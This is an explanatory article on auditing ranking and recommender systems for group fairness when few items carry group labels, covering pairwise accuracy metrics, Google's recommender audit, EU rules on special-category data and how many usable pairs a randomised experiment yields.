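# Fairness auditing of ranked items when group membership is known for only a few: sampling, pair construction and the limits of serving-time corrections

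## What makes an audit hard when few items have a known group?

A fairness audit of a ranking system measures whether the system treats items from one social group worse than the rest. The items may be posts, videos, books or job candidates, and the group is usually defined by a trait of the person behind the item, such as the ethnicity of a video's maker. The comparison would be routine if every item had a label recording its group, but platforms often have these labels for only a small share of their items. With so few labels, an audit can miss small gaps in treatment, and a platform is even more limited in what it can do about the gaps it finds.

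Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) faced this problem at Google, as described in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*. They wanted to know whether a large recommender in live use was ranking a sensitive subgroup of items too low, but they knew the group membership of only a few items.

### How an item comes to be ranked too low

Like many large recommenders, Google's works in two stages. Retrieval systems first search the whole collection for a much smaller set of candidates that look relevant to the query, which here means everything the system knows about the user, plus context such as the time and the device. A second model, the ranker, then predicts whether the user will click on each candidate and how much they will engage with it afterwards, for example by spending time on it or buying it. A formula combines these predictions into a single score, and the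 user sees the items with the highest scores.

The Google audit covers only the ranker. An item that retrieval never returns has no rank, so an audit of the ranker will miss any unfairness at that earlier stage. Beutel and colleagues explicitly assume that retrieval is in some sense fair, and they call for research on what that would mean.

An item may rank low simply because users like it less. A fairness audit checks whether the ranker places a group's items below others that the same users wanted less. Suppose a news site orders the comments under each article by how much it expects the reader to enjoy them. If it regularly puts one group's comments below others that the reader would have enjoyed no more, fewer people read that group's comments, and the group has less of a voice on the site. The stakes are higher in hiring. Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Query Fairness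 Under Unawareness*, point out that recruiters may look only at the top of a ranked list and so overlook qualified candidates further down. Every ranker makes mistakes, so one misplaced comment or candidate does not prove that a ranker is unfair to a group. An audit has to find a pattern across many queries, which requires knowing which items belong to which group.

### Label coverage and subgroup share

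The difficulty of an audit depends on two percentages that are easy to confuse. Label coverage, *c*, is the share of items whose group the platform knows. Subgroup share, *p*, is the share of all items that belong to the subgroup, whether or not they are labelled. Neither determines the other. A bookshop that records every author's nationality has a coverage of 100%, even if only one book in a thousand is by an author of the nationality being studied. A social network that audits its treatment of women's posts may have a subgroup share near one half but know the author's gender for only one post in twenty.

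In the Google case, *p* was about 0.2%, which is not the share of items with labels. Beutel and colleagues give no figure for that share, *c*, and say only that they know group membership "for a small percent of items".

The numbers multiply. If labels fall on items at random, a collection of *N* items contains about *N* × *c* × *p* items that the platform knows to be in the subgroup. For a collection of ten million items:

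| Label coverage (*c*) | Subgroup is 0.2% of items | Subgroup is 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 10,000 |
| 6% | 1,200 | 60,000 |
| 100% | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |

Labels rarely fall at random, so the labelled items may not represent the others. This also makes *p* uncertain, because with low coverage a platform has to estimate the subgroup's size from either the labelled items or an outside source. If members of the subgroup are less willing to identify themselves, the labelled items will understate its size. Beutel and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at 0.2%.

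### Where group labels come from

The most direct way to learn people's group membership is to ask them. LinkedIn does this through a voluntary survey called Self-ID. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*, report that the survey supplies race and ethnicity for about 6% of the company's US members. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, give the same figure and call the sample too sparse for general fairness measurement.

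YouTube has a similar programme for its creators. It announced the plan in December 2020, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Wants To Use Creators’ Data To See If Its Algorithms Target Marginalized People* (2020), and the survey is now open to creators in ten countries, including the US, Brazil, India and Japan. On its page about the programme, YouTube explains that without identity information about its channels, it cannot evaluate at scale how its products work for creators of a particular group. The page gives no coverage figure. Creators can skip any question and delete their answers at any time, so coverage can fall.

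Both surveys label people, and an item takes its label from its maker, so coverage among items can differ from coverage among people. When a recruiter searches LinkedIn, the ranked items are the members themselves, so the 6% applies fairly directly. In a feed of posts, coverage could be well above 6% if a few prolific members answered the survey, or below it if a few declined.

Paid annotation is a second source. Jaenich and colleagues consider it costly and impractical in most settings, and it is harder still for a small subgroup. When *p* is 0.2%, annotators who take items at random will go through about 500 to find one from the subgroup. A different Google team with several of the same members had a similar problem when auditing a classifier that detects breaches of product policy. In *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) could afford human ratings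 for only a small fraction of their examples, and because few examples broke the policy, random sampling turned up few of the ones they most needed. Those raters were judging conduct, which is easier than judging a stranger's ethnicity or religion from a video, and for some traits the item contains no evidence at all.

The third source is inference, in which a model guesses the group from other information. LinkedIn uses a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines two sets of US census tables. One gives the probability of each race or ethnicity *r* among people with surname *s*, and the other gives the probability that a member of each group lives in postal area *g*. The estimate for one person is

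Pr(*r* | *s*, *g*) = Pr(*r* | *s*) · Pr(*g* | *r*) / Σ Pr(*r*′ | *s*) · Pr(*g* | *r*′),

where the sum runs over all six categories *r*′. In a mock example from Badrinarayanan and colleagues, someone named Diaz in one Californian postal area gets a probability of 0.81 of being Hispanic and 0.13 of being white. The formula assumes that within each group surname and location are unrelated, which is not quite true: people named Kim, to take their example, may be more common in Koreatown in Los Angeles than Asian Americans with other surnames. Inference gives nearly every US member an estimate, at the price of errors that an audit then has to deal with.

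Better surveys would not remove the shortage entirely, because some of it is deliberate, and a platform can have good reasons to keep *c* low. Osoba and colleagues warn that if a platform holds group membership data, someone may identify individuals from results that were meant to be anonymous, a later project may use the data to discriminate, and users may lose trust in the platform. They add that these harms most affect the people the measurement is supposed to protect.

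### What EU law allows

European law restricts the collection of labels most tightly for "special categories" of personal data. The annotated text of *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists these categories, which include ethnic origin, religious beliefs, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, but not gender or age.

Until this year, Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act gave only providers of high-risk AI systems a specific legal basis for using such data to counter bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to companies that deploy high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. This matters for ranking because the old rule could already cover a tool that ranks job candidates, since the high-risk class includes systems used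 in employment, but would usually not have covered an ordinary feed of videos or books. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, and Article 4a is in a chapter of the Act that already applies, whereas most duties for high-risk systems will not start until December 2027 or August 2028.

The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For systems outside the high-risk class, the bias must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The company must record why other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not have been enough. It must limit re-use, control and document access, and keep the data from other parties, which complicates any audit by an outsider. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The deletion requirement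 suits a time-limited audit but fits poorly with a live system that would consult a permanent label on every item for years.

The European Commission proposed a test of necessity, which the Council and the Parliament raised to strict necessity, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The digital-rights group EDRi still objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the Omnibus weakens or complicates the safeguards on special-category data.

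Whoever is right about the safeguards, the article is unlikely to raise coverage much by itself. It permits companies to process the data but explicitly does not require them to look for bias. It also does not require anyone to answer a survey.

### Three uses of a label

A platform can use group labels to measure a gap between groups, to train a model that has a smaller gap, or to correct live results. Measuring and training can both work with labels for only a sample of items. In training, engineers use the labelled items to change what the model learns, and the finished model then scores every item without needing its group label. At Google, Beutel and colleagues trained a ranker on a random half of their experimental data and evaluated it on the other half.

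To correct live results, for example by adding a bonus to the score of every subgroup item or reserving some of the top places for the subgroup, a platform must know which of the candidates for each query belong to the subgroup. Labels on other items do not help. Beutel and colleagues say they could not use this kind of correction because too few items had group labels.

Measurement and training depend mainly on the number of labelled items, whereas a live correction depends on their share of all items. A platform with a billion items and labels for 1% of them has ten million labelled items. If 0.2% of those belong to the subgroup, an audit has about 20,000 subgroup items to work with, which may be plenty. A live correction, however, still lacks labels for 99% of the platform's items when a query arrives.

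Besides low coverage, platforms' commitments about how they use group data are an obstacle. YouTube tells creators that their answers will not affect how any individual video or channel performs, though it may use them to evaluate its systems and improve their training. Similarly, Badrinarayanan and colleagues say that LinkedIn does not use its estimates to change how its AI systems treat a particular member. These commitments would rule out a live correction based on the data even if every creator and member had a label.

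### Missing groups and missing outcomes

Besides group membership, an audit can also lack outcomes, meaning whether a user would have liked an item that the system never showed. Researchers often call both of these "labels", which can cause confusion. *Measuring Fairness in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems with Missing Labels* (Dong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is about missing outcomes at the video platform TikTok.

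An audit can miss unfairness when it lacks data on whether users would have liked the items they weren't shown. Suppose a system ranks two groups of items. From each group, it has shown 100 items to users who liked them and has held back about 100,000. If users would have disliked everything the system held back, both groups got all the exposure they merited. If users would instead have liked 100 of the first group's hidden items, the system showed only half of the items users would have liked from that group, but all of them from the second. The records of what users saw and liked are identical in both cases, so an auditor who counts every hidden item as disliked, a common shortcut, will report perfect fairness in both.

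Knowing every item's group would not help here, since the example already assumes it. A model that predicts users' tastes would not help either, because two such models may agree on everything the system has shown and disagree about the rest. Dong and colleagues propose random traffic, in which the platform picks a small part of its recommendations at random and so learns how users respond to items it would otherwise not have shown. Google's team did something similar by showing users random pairs of candidates in a small share of queries, but they still could not learn how much a user would have engaged with the item left unclicked.

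Random traffic does not supply missing group labels, however, and an audit needs items with both a known group and a known outcome. The TikTok researchers released 300,000 rows of random traffic along with an attribute based on the creator's age. If group labels had covered only 6% of those rows, the same share of LinkedIn's US members that Self-ID covers, 18,000 would have been usable. With a subgroup as small as Google's, about 36 of those usable rows would have concerned a subgroup item.

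## What does pairwise accuracy measure?

Beutel and colleagues audit a ranker by comparing pairs of items. When a user clicked one candidate and not another, they check whether the ranker had given the clicked item the higher score. They use pairs because an item's prediction alone doesn't show whether the item ranks too low. An item with a predicted 60% chance of a click will top the list if every other candidate has a lower prediction, but will rank low if many have higher ones. An auditor can check a spam filter's predictions against a fixed threshold, but a ranker only orders items relative to the other candidates for the same query.

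### Defining the metric

Pairwise accuracy is the probability that it had. For two candidates *j* and *k* for the same query,

pairwise accuracy = Pr( score(*j*) > score(*k*) | the user clicked *j* but not *k* ),

where the score is the single number that the system computes from its predictions of clicks and later engagement. A ranker that orders items at random has a pairwise accuracy of 0.5, and one that always puts the clicked item higher has an accuracy of 1.

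The simplest fairness test compares this accuracy between pairs in which the clicked item belongs to the subgroup and pairs in which it belongs to the rest. Clickbait can make this test misleading. Suppose one group's videos have lurid titles, so users often click them and leave after five seconds, while users watch the other group's videos to the end. A ranker that gives weight to viewing time will rightly place the lurid videos low, so it will often rank a clicked lurid video below a video the user did not click. An auditor who looked only at clicks would report unfairness to the clickbait makers, and an engineer who then closed the gap would promote videos that users do not value.

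Beutel and colleagues avoid this by comparing only clicks that led to the same amount of engagement, *z*, which they sort into four levels. The condition applies only to the clicked item, since nobody knows how long the user would have spent on the unclicked item.

The group of the unclicked item matters too. Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2020), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, offer a compact notation for this, the "group-dependent pairwise accuracy". With S for the subgroup, R for the rest and Google's engagement condition added, it reads

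*A*(S > R | *z*) = Pr( score(*j*) > score(*k*) | the user clicked *j* but not *k*, *j* is in S, *k* is in R, engagement with *j* is *z* ).

This is the accuracy on mixed pairs in which the user wanted the subgroup item. Swapping the letters gives *A*(R > S | *z*), for mixed pairs in which the user wanted the other item. *A*(S > S | *z*) and *A*(R > R | *z*) cover the same-group pairs. With *K* groups there are *K* × *K* such accuracies. The Google definitions ask for three equalities, each of which must hold at every level of engagement:

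| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Overall pairwise fairness | *A*(S > any \| *z*) = *A*(R > any \| *z*) |
| Same-group pairwise fairness | *A*(S > S \| *z*) = *A*(R > R \| *z*) |
| Mixed-pair fairness | *A*(S > R \| *z*) = *A*(R > S \| *z*) |

### Why overall accuracy is not enough

Beutel and colleagues use an example with six items, three from group A and three from group B, to show why the separate criteria are needed. In one case the ranker orders them [A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3] and the user clicks A1. In another it orders them [A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3] and the user clicks B1. In both cases the clicked item ranks fourth, above two of the five unclicked items.

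| Pairs ranked correctly | A1 clicked in [A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3] | B1 clicked in [A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3] |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Same-group pairs | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Mixed pairs | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Both rankings serve the user badly. But when the user wanted B1, the ranker had put every group A item above every group B item, which only the mixed pairs show.

Overall accuracy is a weighted sum of the other two. In the table, two fifths of the pairs are same-group and three fifths are mixed, so the A1 case gives 2/5 × 0 + 3/5 × 2/3 = 2/5, and the B1 case gives 2/5 × 1 + 3/5 × 0 = 2/5. In general, for clicked subgroup items,

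*A*(S > any | *z*) = *w* · *A*(S > S | *z*) + (1 − *w*) · *A*(S > R | *z*),

where *w* is the probability that the unclicked item also belongs to the subgroup. The rest has a formula of the same form with its own weight. When the subgroup is tiny, the two weights are very different. If subgroup items are as rare among the candidates as in Google's whole collection, about 0.2%, a clicked subgroup item nearly always faces an item from the rest, and so does a clicked item from the rest. The overall comparison then sets the subgroup's accuracy in mixed pairs against the rest's accuracy in same-group pairs, which is not a like-for-like comparison.

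Another reason to separate the two kinds of pair, according to Narasimhan and colleagues, is that preference data can be less reliable between groups than within them. If sports fans rate sports videos and keen cooks rate cooking shows, the ratings within each group may be accurate, but few raters can judge a sports video against a cooking show. In such cases they suggest testing only the same-group pairs. That would be a poor choice for an audit of under-ranking, because the B1 case above gets a perfect score on a same-group test.

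### The gaps in Google's recommender

Beutel and colleagues found that, before any attempt to fix the ranker, pairwise accuracy was higher for items outside the subgroup than for items in it, by 8.3% in all pairs, 14.9% in same-group pairs and 35.6% in mixed pairs. These differences are relative, so in mixed pairs the accuracy for the other items was 1.356 times the accuracy for the subgroup, after a simple average over the four engagement levels. The team withheld the accuracies as too sensitive, so the gap in percentage points is unknown. But because no accuracy can exceed 1, the ranker put a clicked subgroup item above an unclicked item from outside the subgroup at most 74% of the time.

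It may seem odd that the overall gap is smaller than both of the gaps that make it up. The unequal weights explain it. The accuracies below are invented, but they reproduce all three published ratios if subgroup items make up 0.2% of candidates:

| | Unclicked item from the subgroup | Unclicked item from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked item from the subgroup | 0.603 | 0.640 |
| Clicked item from the rest | 0.868 | 0.693 |

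The overall gap is close to 0.693 / 0.640, or 8.3%. The 0.868 reflects how easily items from the rest beat subgroup items, but it has little effect on this gap because such pairs are rare among all the pairs in which a user clicked an item from the rest. The invented numbers are also consistent with the team's finding that the ranker was notably more accurate for the rest in mixed pairs than in same-group pairs. The team took this as a sign that the model was exploiting the difference between the groups. An auditor who computed only the overall gap would have found a modest problem and missed the serious one in mixed pairs.

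The overall figure also doesn't show that the gap reverses as engagement rises. The ranker placed subgroup items too low among clicks that led to little engagement, but slightly too high among clicks that led to a lot. In mixed pairs, the subgroup was worse off at every level of engagement.

The 14.9% gap in same-group pairs arose because the subgroup is small and its items resemble one another, whereas the other items are varied. When two items are nearly identical, which one a user clicks is close to chance, and no ranker can predict it well. After the team removed comparisons between highly similar subgroup items, they found no meaningful difference between the groups. They do not report how similar two items had to be, or how many pairs they removed. Pairwise accuracy therefore depends on how hard the pairs are as well as on how good the ranker is, and one group's pairs may be harder.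 The team concentrated on the mixed pairs from then on.

### Accurate predictions and unequal rankings

Auditors often check predictions item by item instead. One common test is calibration, which means, for example, that users should click 60% of the items to which the model gives a 60% chance of a click. Another is whether the average squared error is the same for both groups. Beutel and colleagues prove that a model can pass either test and still fail a pairwise test, and a single small example can show both results.

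Take twenty candidates for one query, ten from group A and ten from group B, and suppose that the user would click six of the A items and four of the B items. A lazy model predicts 0.6 for every A item and 0.4 for every B item, and the system ranks by predicted clicks alone. The model is perfectly calibrated in each group. Its squared errors are equal too:

- Group A: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24
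- Group B: 0.4 × (1 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.4)² = 0.24

Yet every A item ranks above every B item. In mixed pairs, the model is always right when the user wanted the A item and never right when the user wanted the B item. Within each group, all the scores are tied, so a random tie-break gives an accuracy of 0.5. Across all pairs, a clicked A item ranks above 80% of the unclicked items, and a clicked B item ranks above 30%.

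Real models can show a milder form of this behaviour. When a model has little information about an item, its best guess leans towards the average for similar items. If group membership correlates with popularity, the less popular group's best items then get scores that are too low, even if the model's overall accuracy is good. A simulation in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* had 5,000 queries, each with one relevant candidate and ten irrelevant ones, and about 10% of candidates belonged to the minority group. A model trained only for accuracy ordered 92% of pairs correctly, but its two mixed-pair accuracies differed by 28 percentage points.

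Google's production ranker seems to fit this account. Beutel and colleagues measured how often users clicked the subgroup item in a mixed pair, and how often the ranker placed that item higher, regardless of which item the user clicked. At nearly all engagement levels, users clicked the subgroup item less often than the other item, and the ranker placed it higher about as often as users clicked it. So the 35.6% gap arose in a system that reflected the groups' average popularity fairly well.

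Whether such a gap is unfair is open to argument. One defense of the ranker is that it gave each group about as many wins as users did. But the metric concerns the cases in which a user wanted the subgroup item, and the ranker failed more often in those cases. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, acknowledge of a very similar metric that calling a gap wrong when the groups' base rates differ requires the moral premise that a deserving member of either group should run the same risk of a ranking error. This premise seems reasonable for under-ranking, since a maker whose video a user would have enjoyed gains nothing from the group's average being right. The gap doesn't show that the model is prejudiced, however. A perfect ranker would have no gap, so better information about individual items could narrow it.

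### The same metric in risk scores

The metric that Kallus and Zhou propose is called xAUC. It builds on the AUC, the "area under the curve", a standard measure of how well a score separates two outcomes. The AUC equals the probability that a random person with the positive outcome scores above a random person with the negative one, which makes it a pairwise accuracy over one big list, with no queries. The xAUC takes the two people from different groups:

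xAUC(*a*, *b*) = Pr( score of a random positive from *a* > score of a random negative from *b* ).

This is the same as *A*(*a* > *b*), except that it has no queries or engagement levels. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) therefore lists equal xAUCs and mixed-pair fairness as the same constraint.

The main case study uses data on 6,167 people from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Kallus and Zhou trained their own model on these data to rank people who did not reoffend within two years above people who committed a violent offence. By the usual tests, it treated Black and white defendants alike. The average squared errors were 0.208 and 0.210, and the AUC within each group was slightly higher for Black defendants, at 0.737 against 0.701. But when the model compared a white defendant who did not reoffend with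 a Black defendant who did, it ranked the white defendant as safer 81.3% of the time. When the Black defendant was the one who did not reoffend, it ranked the pair correctly only 60.4% of the time. The first rate is 34.6% higher than the second, almost the same relative gap as in Google's mixed pairs. A second model, which they trained specifically to order pairs correctly, had a wider gap.

The maker of COMPAS defended its tool against charges of bias partly by citing similar AUCs within each group, but these results show that this comparison establishes little. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) adds a further objection, that each group's AUC is an average over many possible cut-off scores, weighted by where that group's own scores lie. Two groups with different score distributions therefore get different weightings, even if the court applies a single cut-off to everyone. The paper proposes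 using the same weighting for both groups, ideally one that matches the decisions actually made.

Researchers still use the split between the two kinds of pair. *FairPOT* (2025) measures unfairness as the absolute difference between the two xAUCs. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) applies both comparisons to models that predict when something will happen to a patient, where the ranking might decide whom an emergency room treats first. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) compares every same-group and mixed accuracy with the overall AUC instead of with each other. An absolute difference does not show which group is ahead, so an audit should also report the direction. In *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, a model tested on ranking experts by their mailing-list posts used gender as a strong signal of expertise and often ranked women above men.

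### Average position and the top of the list

Item makers care about where their items appear, so it would help if equal pairwise accuracy guaranteed equal positions. Beutel and colleagues offer a theorem to that effect: if a recommender achieves overall pairwise fairness, clicked items with the same engagement have the same average position in both groups. The argument is short. An item's position among *n* candidates is *n* minus the number of candidates that score below it. If a clicked item outscores each of the other *n* − 1 with probability *A*, its expected position is

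*n* − (*n* − 1) · *A*.

Equal *A* gives equal expected positions only if *n* is also equal. Suppose both groups have an accuracy of 0.75, and users click subgroup items in queries with 101 candidates and other items in queries with 21. The expected position is then 26 for the clicked subgroup items and 6 for the other clicked items.

Even the same mix of queries for both groups does not save the theorem. In the next example, half of each group's clicks come from short lists and half from long ones, and each query counts equally:

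| | 21 candidates | 101 candidates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup: accuracy | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Subgroup: expected position | 3 | 41 | 22 |
| Rest: accuracy | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Rest: expected position | 9 | 11 | 10 |

The theorem therefore requires every query to have the same number of candidates, or at least a number unrelated to both group and accuracy. It also assumes that the user clicks only one candidate, because a clicked item's position depends on all the other candidates, whereas pairwise accuracy compares it only with the unclicked ones. Google's system may meet the first condition, since, as described, it retrieves a fixed number of items, but an auditor of another system would have to check this.

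Equal average positions do not guarantee equal attention. Positions 1 and 19 average 10, as do 10 and 10, but an item in first place gets far more views than one in tenth. The survey *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2020) notes that pairwise fairness metrics have no way to weight positions. A mistake between places 1 and 2 counts as much as one between places 199 and 200.

Vogel and colleagues show that two groups can have equal pairwise accuracies but very different error rates at a particular cut-off. In their example, a bank scores loan applicants from two groups. Applicants who would repay have the same chance of outscoring applicants who would not, whichever group each comes from. Those who would not repay have the same distribution of scores in both groups. All four pairwise accuracies are therefore equal, and every criterion in this section is met. But if the bank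 lends only to people who score above 0.85, it rejects 30% of the reliable borrowers in one group and 60% in the other. The top few places in a feed work like a high cut-off, so an audit of a system that shows ten items out of several hundred candidates should also check how often wanted items from each group reach the top ten.

### Items that retrieval never returns

Pairs contain only candidates, the items that retrieval returns, so a group can lose items at retrieval without any effect on its pairwise accuracy. Suppose users would click 1,000 items from the subgroup and 1,000 from the rest if they saw them, and retrieval returns 100 from the subgroup and 900 from the rest. If the ranker then orders 80% of pairs correctly for both groups, it passes the overall test, even though users never see nine tenths of the subgroup items they would have clicked.

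Repairing retrieval could even make the audit results worse. Suppose the repaired system retrieves 800 more of the subgroup's items, and the ranker, which has seen few similar items, orders only 60% of their pairs correctly. The subgroup's accuracy falls from 80% to about 62%. The audit now shows a new gap, although the subgroup is much better off.

*Random Isn't Always Fair* (Bower, Lum and colleagues, 2022) uses an invented example to show how much candidate sets can affect the outcome. Ten users each receive four candidates from ten producers and look only at the top one. Producer J is a candidate for every user, usually as the weakest match, while the others are each candidates for three or four users. Ranking by relevance gives every producer exactly one view. Shuffling the candidates gives J 2.5 views on average and six of the others 0.75 each. The random order distributes views less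 equally, yet it would pass all the pairwise tests because its pairwise accuracy is 0.5 for every group. According to the paper, such imbalances occur in practice, for instance when a system fills short candidate lists with popular items.

A better ranker cannot make up for losses at retrieval. Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2024), in *From Models to Systems*, prove that if retrieval finds worse items for one group of users, a gap in how well the system serves the groups remains even when everything after retrieval is optimal. For groups of items, Wang and Joachims (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, describe candidate sets that are "irrecoverably unfair". If an online shop's retrieval stage misses products from small businesses, too few of their relevant products may be left for any ranker to show.

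An auditor can try to include items beyond the candidates. For book recommendations, Raj and Ekstrand compared the model's score for each book a user had read with its scores for 10,000 books the user had not rated. This comparison requires access to the model's scores, which outsiders rarely have. It also treats every unrated book as unwanted, the same assumption that can hide unfairness when outcomes are missing. Wang and Joachims instead change retrieval so that it selects enough relevant items from each group. Their method assumes the platform knows every item's group.

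## How is a dataset of item pairs built?

An auditor computes pairwise accuracy from pairs of items in which a user clicked one and not the other. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) notes that a sample of pairs is enough to estimate the metric, and that only the sampled items need group labels. In their original form, measures of each group's exposure require data on the complete ranking.

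Beutel and colleagues collected their pairs in an experiment on live users instead of taking them from the platform's log of what it showed and what users clicked. They did this because the log has no outcomes for items that the ranker under audit placed too low for anyone to see.

### The randomised experiment

The experiment runs on a small percentage of queries, so few users get worse recommendations. Beutel and colleagues do not give the figure, but Dong and colleagues suggest fewer than one request in a thousand for the random traffic at TikTok. If the platform picks the queries at random, they resemble its normal traffic. They still come only from current users, so the sample misses people who left because the platform never showed them what they wanted.

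For each of these queries, the system draws two items at random from the candidates that retrieval returned. Every candidate has the same chance, including those the ranker would have ranked low, so the ranker no longer determines which items users can click, although retrieval still does. At TikTok, Dong and colleagues draw from the whole candidate pool instead, which includes items that retrieval would have left out but probably produces fewer clicks, since a random video seldom suits a particular user.

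The system then shows the two items in positions two and three, in random order. The order matters because users tend to click whatever is near the top. Radlinski and Joachims, in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, found that users of a search engine for academic articles clicked the fifth result in only about 5% of queries, but clicked the fiftieth result more often than that when it was moved to first or second place. Random order gives each item in a pair the same chance of the better position, so position doesn't systematically favor either group. Google's team does not explain why it left the top position unchanged, but this lets every user keep the system's best recommendation.

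Radlinski and Joachims had used a gentler version of the same idea, randomly swapping neighbouring search results. Users hardly notice, but the swaps only produce pairs of items that the ranker already places side by side. Google's random draw also produces pairs that the ranker would have placed far apart, which an audit of under-ranking needs.

Next, if the user clicks either item, the system records the query, the pair, the clicked item and the engagement that followed. Only a small fraction of the experimental queries lead to such a click. A pair without a click does not show which item the user preferred, so leaving it out does not affect the metric. However, people who click a lot have more influence on the results than people who rarely do.

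The team then sorts the clicks into its four levels of engagement and uses a random half of the pairs for training and the other half for evaluation. Without this split, a model could look fair because it had memorised the test pairs. A popular subgroup item may still appear in both halves, and the model may have learned to rank that one item well without treating the rest of the subgroup any better. When few subgroup items are labelled, it is safer to keep all the pairs that contain a given subgroup item in the same half.

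### What randomisation does not remove

Random order spreads position-driven clicks evenly over the two groups but does not remove them, and they can make a perfect ranker look unfair. Suppose users prefer the subgroup item in 300 of 1,000 mixed pairs and the other item in 700, and the ranker always puts the preferred item higher. In a random fifth of the pairs, the user clicks the item in position two regardless of preference.

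| | User clicked the subgroup item | User clicked the other item |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks that follow the user's preference | 240 | 560 |
| Clicks on whatever is in position two | 100 | 100 |
| Pairs in which the ranker put the clicked item higher | 270 of 340 | 630 of 660 |
| Measured accuracy | 79% | 95% |

The audit measures a relative gap of 20% for a ranker that made no mistakes. The careless clicks are split equally between the groups, but they make up a larger share of the clicks on the less popular one. They could cause part of Google's 35.6% gap, since users clicked the subgroup item less often at nearly all levels of engagement. They are unlikely to explain all of it. Among clicks that led to high engagement, users chose the two groups' items almost equally often, so careless clicks would lower both accuracies by about the same amount, but the subgroup's accuracy was still lower.

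Clicks also depend on how an item looks. Radlinski and Joachims warn that a misleadingly attractive summary can draw clicks to a poor result, and that users may skip a result they already know. They also found that a poor result made users slightly less likely to click the one below it. Prejudice is the most serious problem of this kind for a fairness audit. If users avoid videos because of the maker's name or face, the experiment records their avoidance as a lack of interest, and a ranker that has learned the same prejudice gets a good score.

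A further problem is that different groups' items may appeal to different users. Several members of the Google team later studied this with others in Prost, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness*. Rankers often work better for regular users, about whom the platform knows more, than for casual ones. In this invented example, the subgroup is behind among both kinds of user but ahead overall:

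| | Regular users | Casual users | All clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the user clicked the subgroup item | 80% | 55% | 75% |
| Share of the subgroup's clicks | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Accuracy when the user clicked the other item | 85% | 60% | 65% |
| Share of the other items' clicks | 20% | 80% | 100% |

A random experiment usually yields at most one clicked item per user, so the groups usually can't be compared for each user separately. Prost and colleagues instead reweight the clicks so that both groups' clicks come from the same mix of users. If half the weight goes to each kind of user, the accuracies above become 67.5% for the subgroup and 72.5% for the rest. They found the same conflict between the overall and reweighted comparisons in a real recommender. They consider both comparisons legitimate. The overall figure reflects everything that affects a group's makers, including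 which users their items appeal to, while the reweighted figure isolates how the ranker treats the two groups for the same users. But reweighting requires enough labelled clicks from each kind of user, which may be very hard to get.

### How many pairs have usable labels?

Suppose an experiment has produced *N* = 10 million clicked pairs, coverage *c* is 5% and the subgroup share *p* is 0.2%. Assume that labels are assigned at random and that subgroup items are as common in the pairs as in the whole collection. The probability that an item in a pair is a labelled subgroup item is then *cp*, or 1 in 10,000.

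| Kind of pair | Formula | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed pair, both labels known | 2*Nc*²*p*(1 − *p*) | 100 |
| Two subgroup items, both labels known | *Nc*²*p*² | 0.1 |
| A labelled subgroup item with any other item | about 2*Ncp* | 2,000 |
| Mixed pair, if every item had a label | 2*Np*(1 − *p*) | 39,900 |

Ten million pairs thus yield about 100 that can enter the mixed-pair comparison. If half of them go to training, 50 remain for evaluation. Splitting these by whether the user clicked the subgroup item or the other one, and then by four levels of engagement, leaves about six pairs in each cell. Ten million is also a generous assumption, because if users click one of the two items in 2% of experimental queries, the platform has to run the experiment on 500 million queries to collect that many pairs.

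Because both items need a label, the number of mixed pairs is proportional to the square of coverage. Doubling *c* to 10% would give about 400 pairs, and halving it would give 25. Same-group pairs for the subgroup are much rarer. To get 1,000 of them, a platform would need 100 billion clicked pairs at 5% coverage, and 250 million even with full labelling.

Beutel and colleagues nevertheless report same-group accuracy for the subgroup at each of four engagement levels, without saying how many pairs they had. Subgroup items may have appeared together more often than they would by chance, since candidates for the same query tend to be similar. Otherwise, the team must have had a very large experiment or some way of getting more subgroup pairs than a uniform draw would give.

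### Counting unlabelled items as "the rest"

One way to get from 100 pairs to 2,000 is to treat every item without a subgroup label as one of the rest. An auditor then needs only one label per pair, so the yield depends on *c* instead of *c*². The price is that some of the supposed outsiders are subgroup members whom nobody has labelled. Among the items paired with a labelled subgroup item, their share is

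*h* = *p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *cp*).

At 5% coverage, *h* is about 0.2% when the subgroup is 0.2% of items, but about 29% when it is 30% of items.

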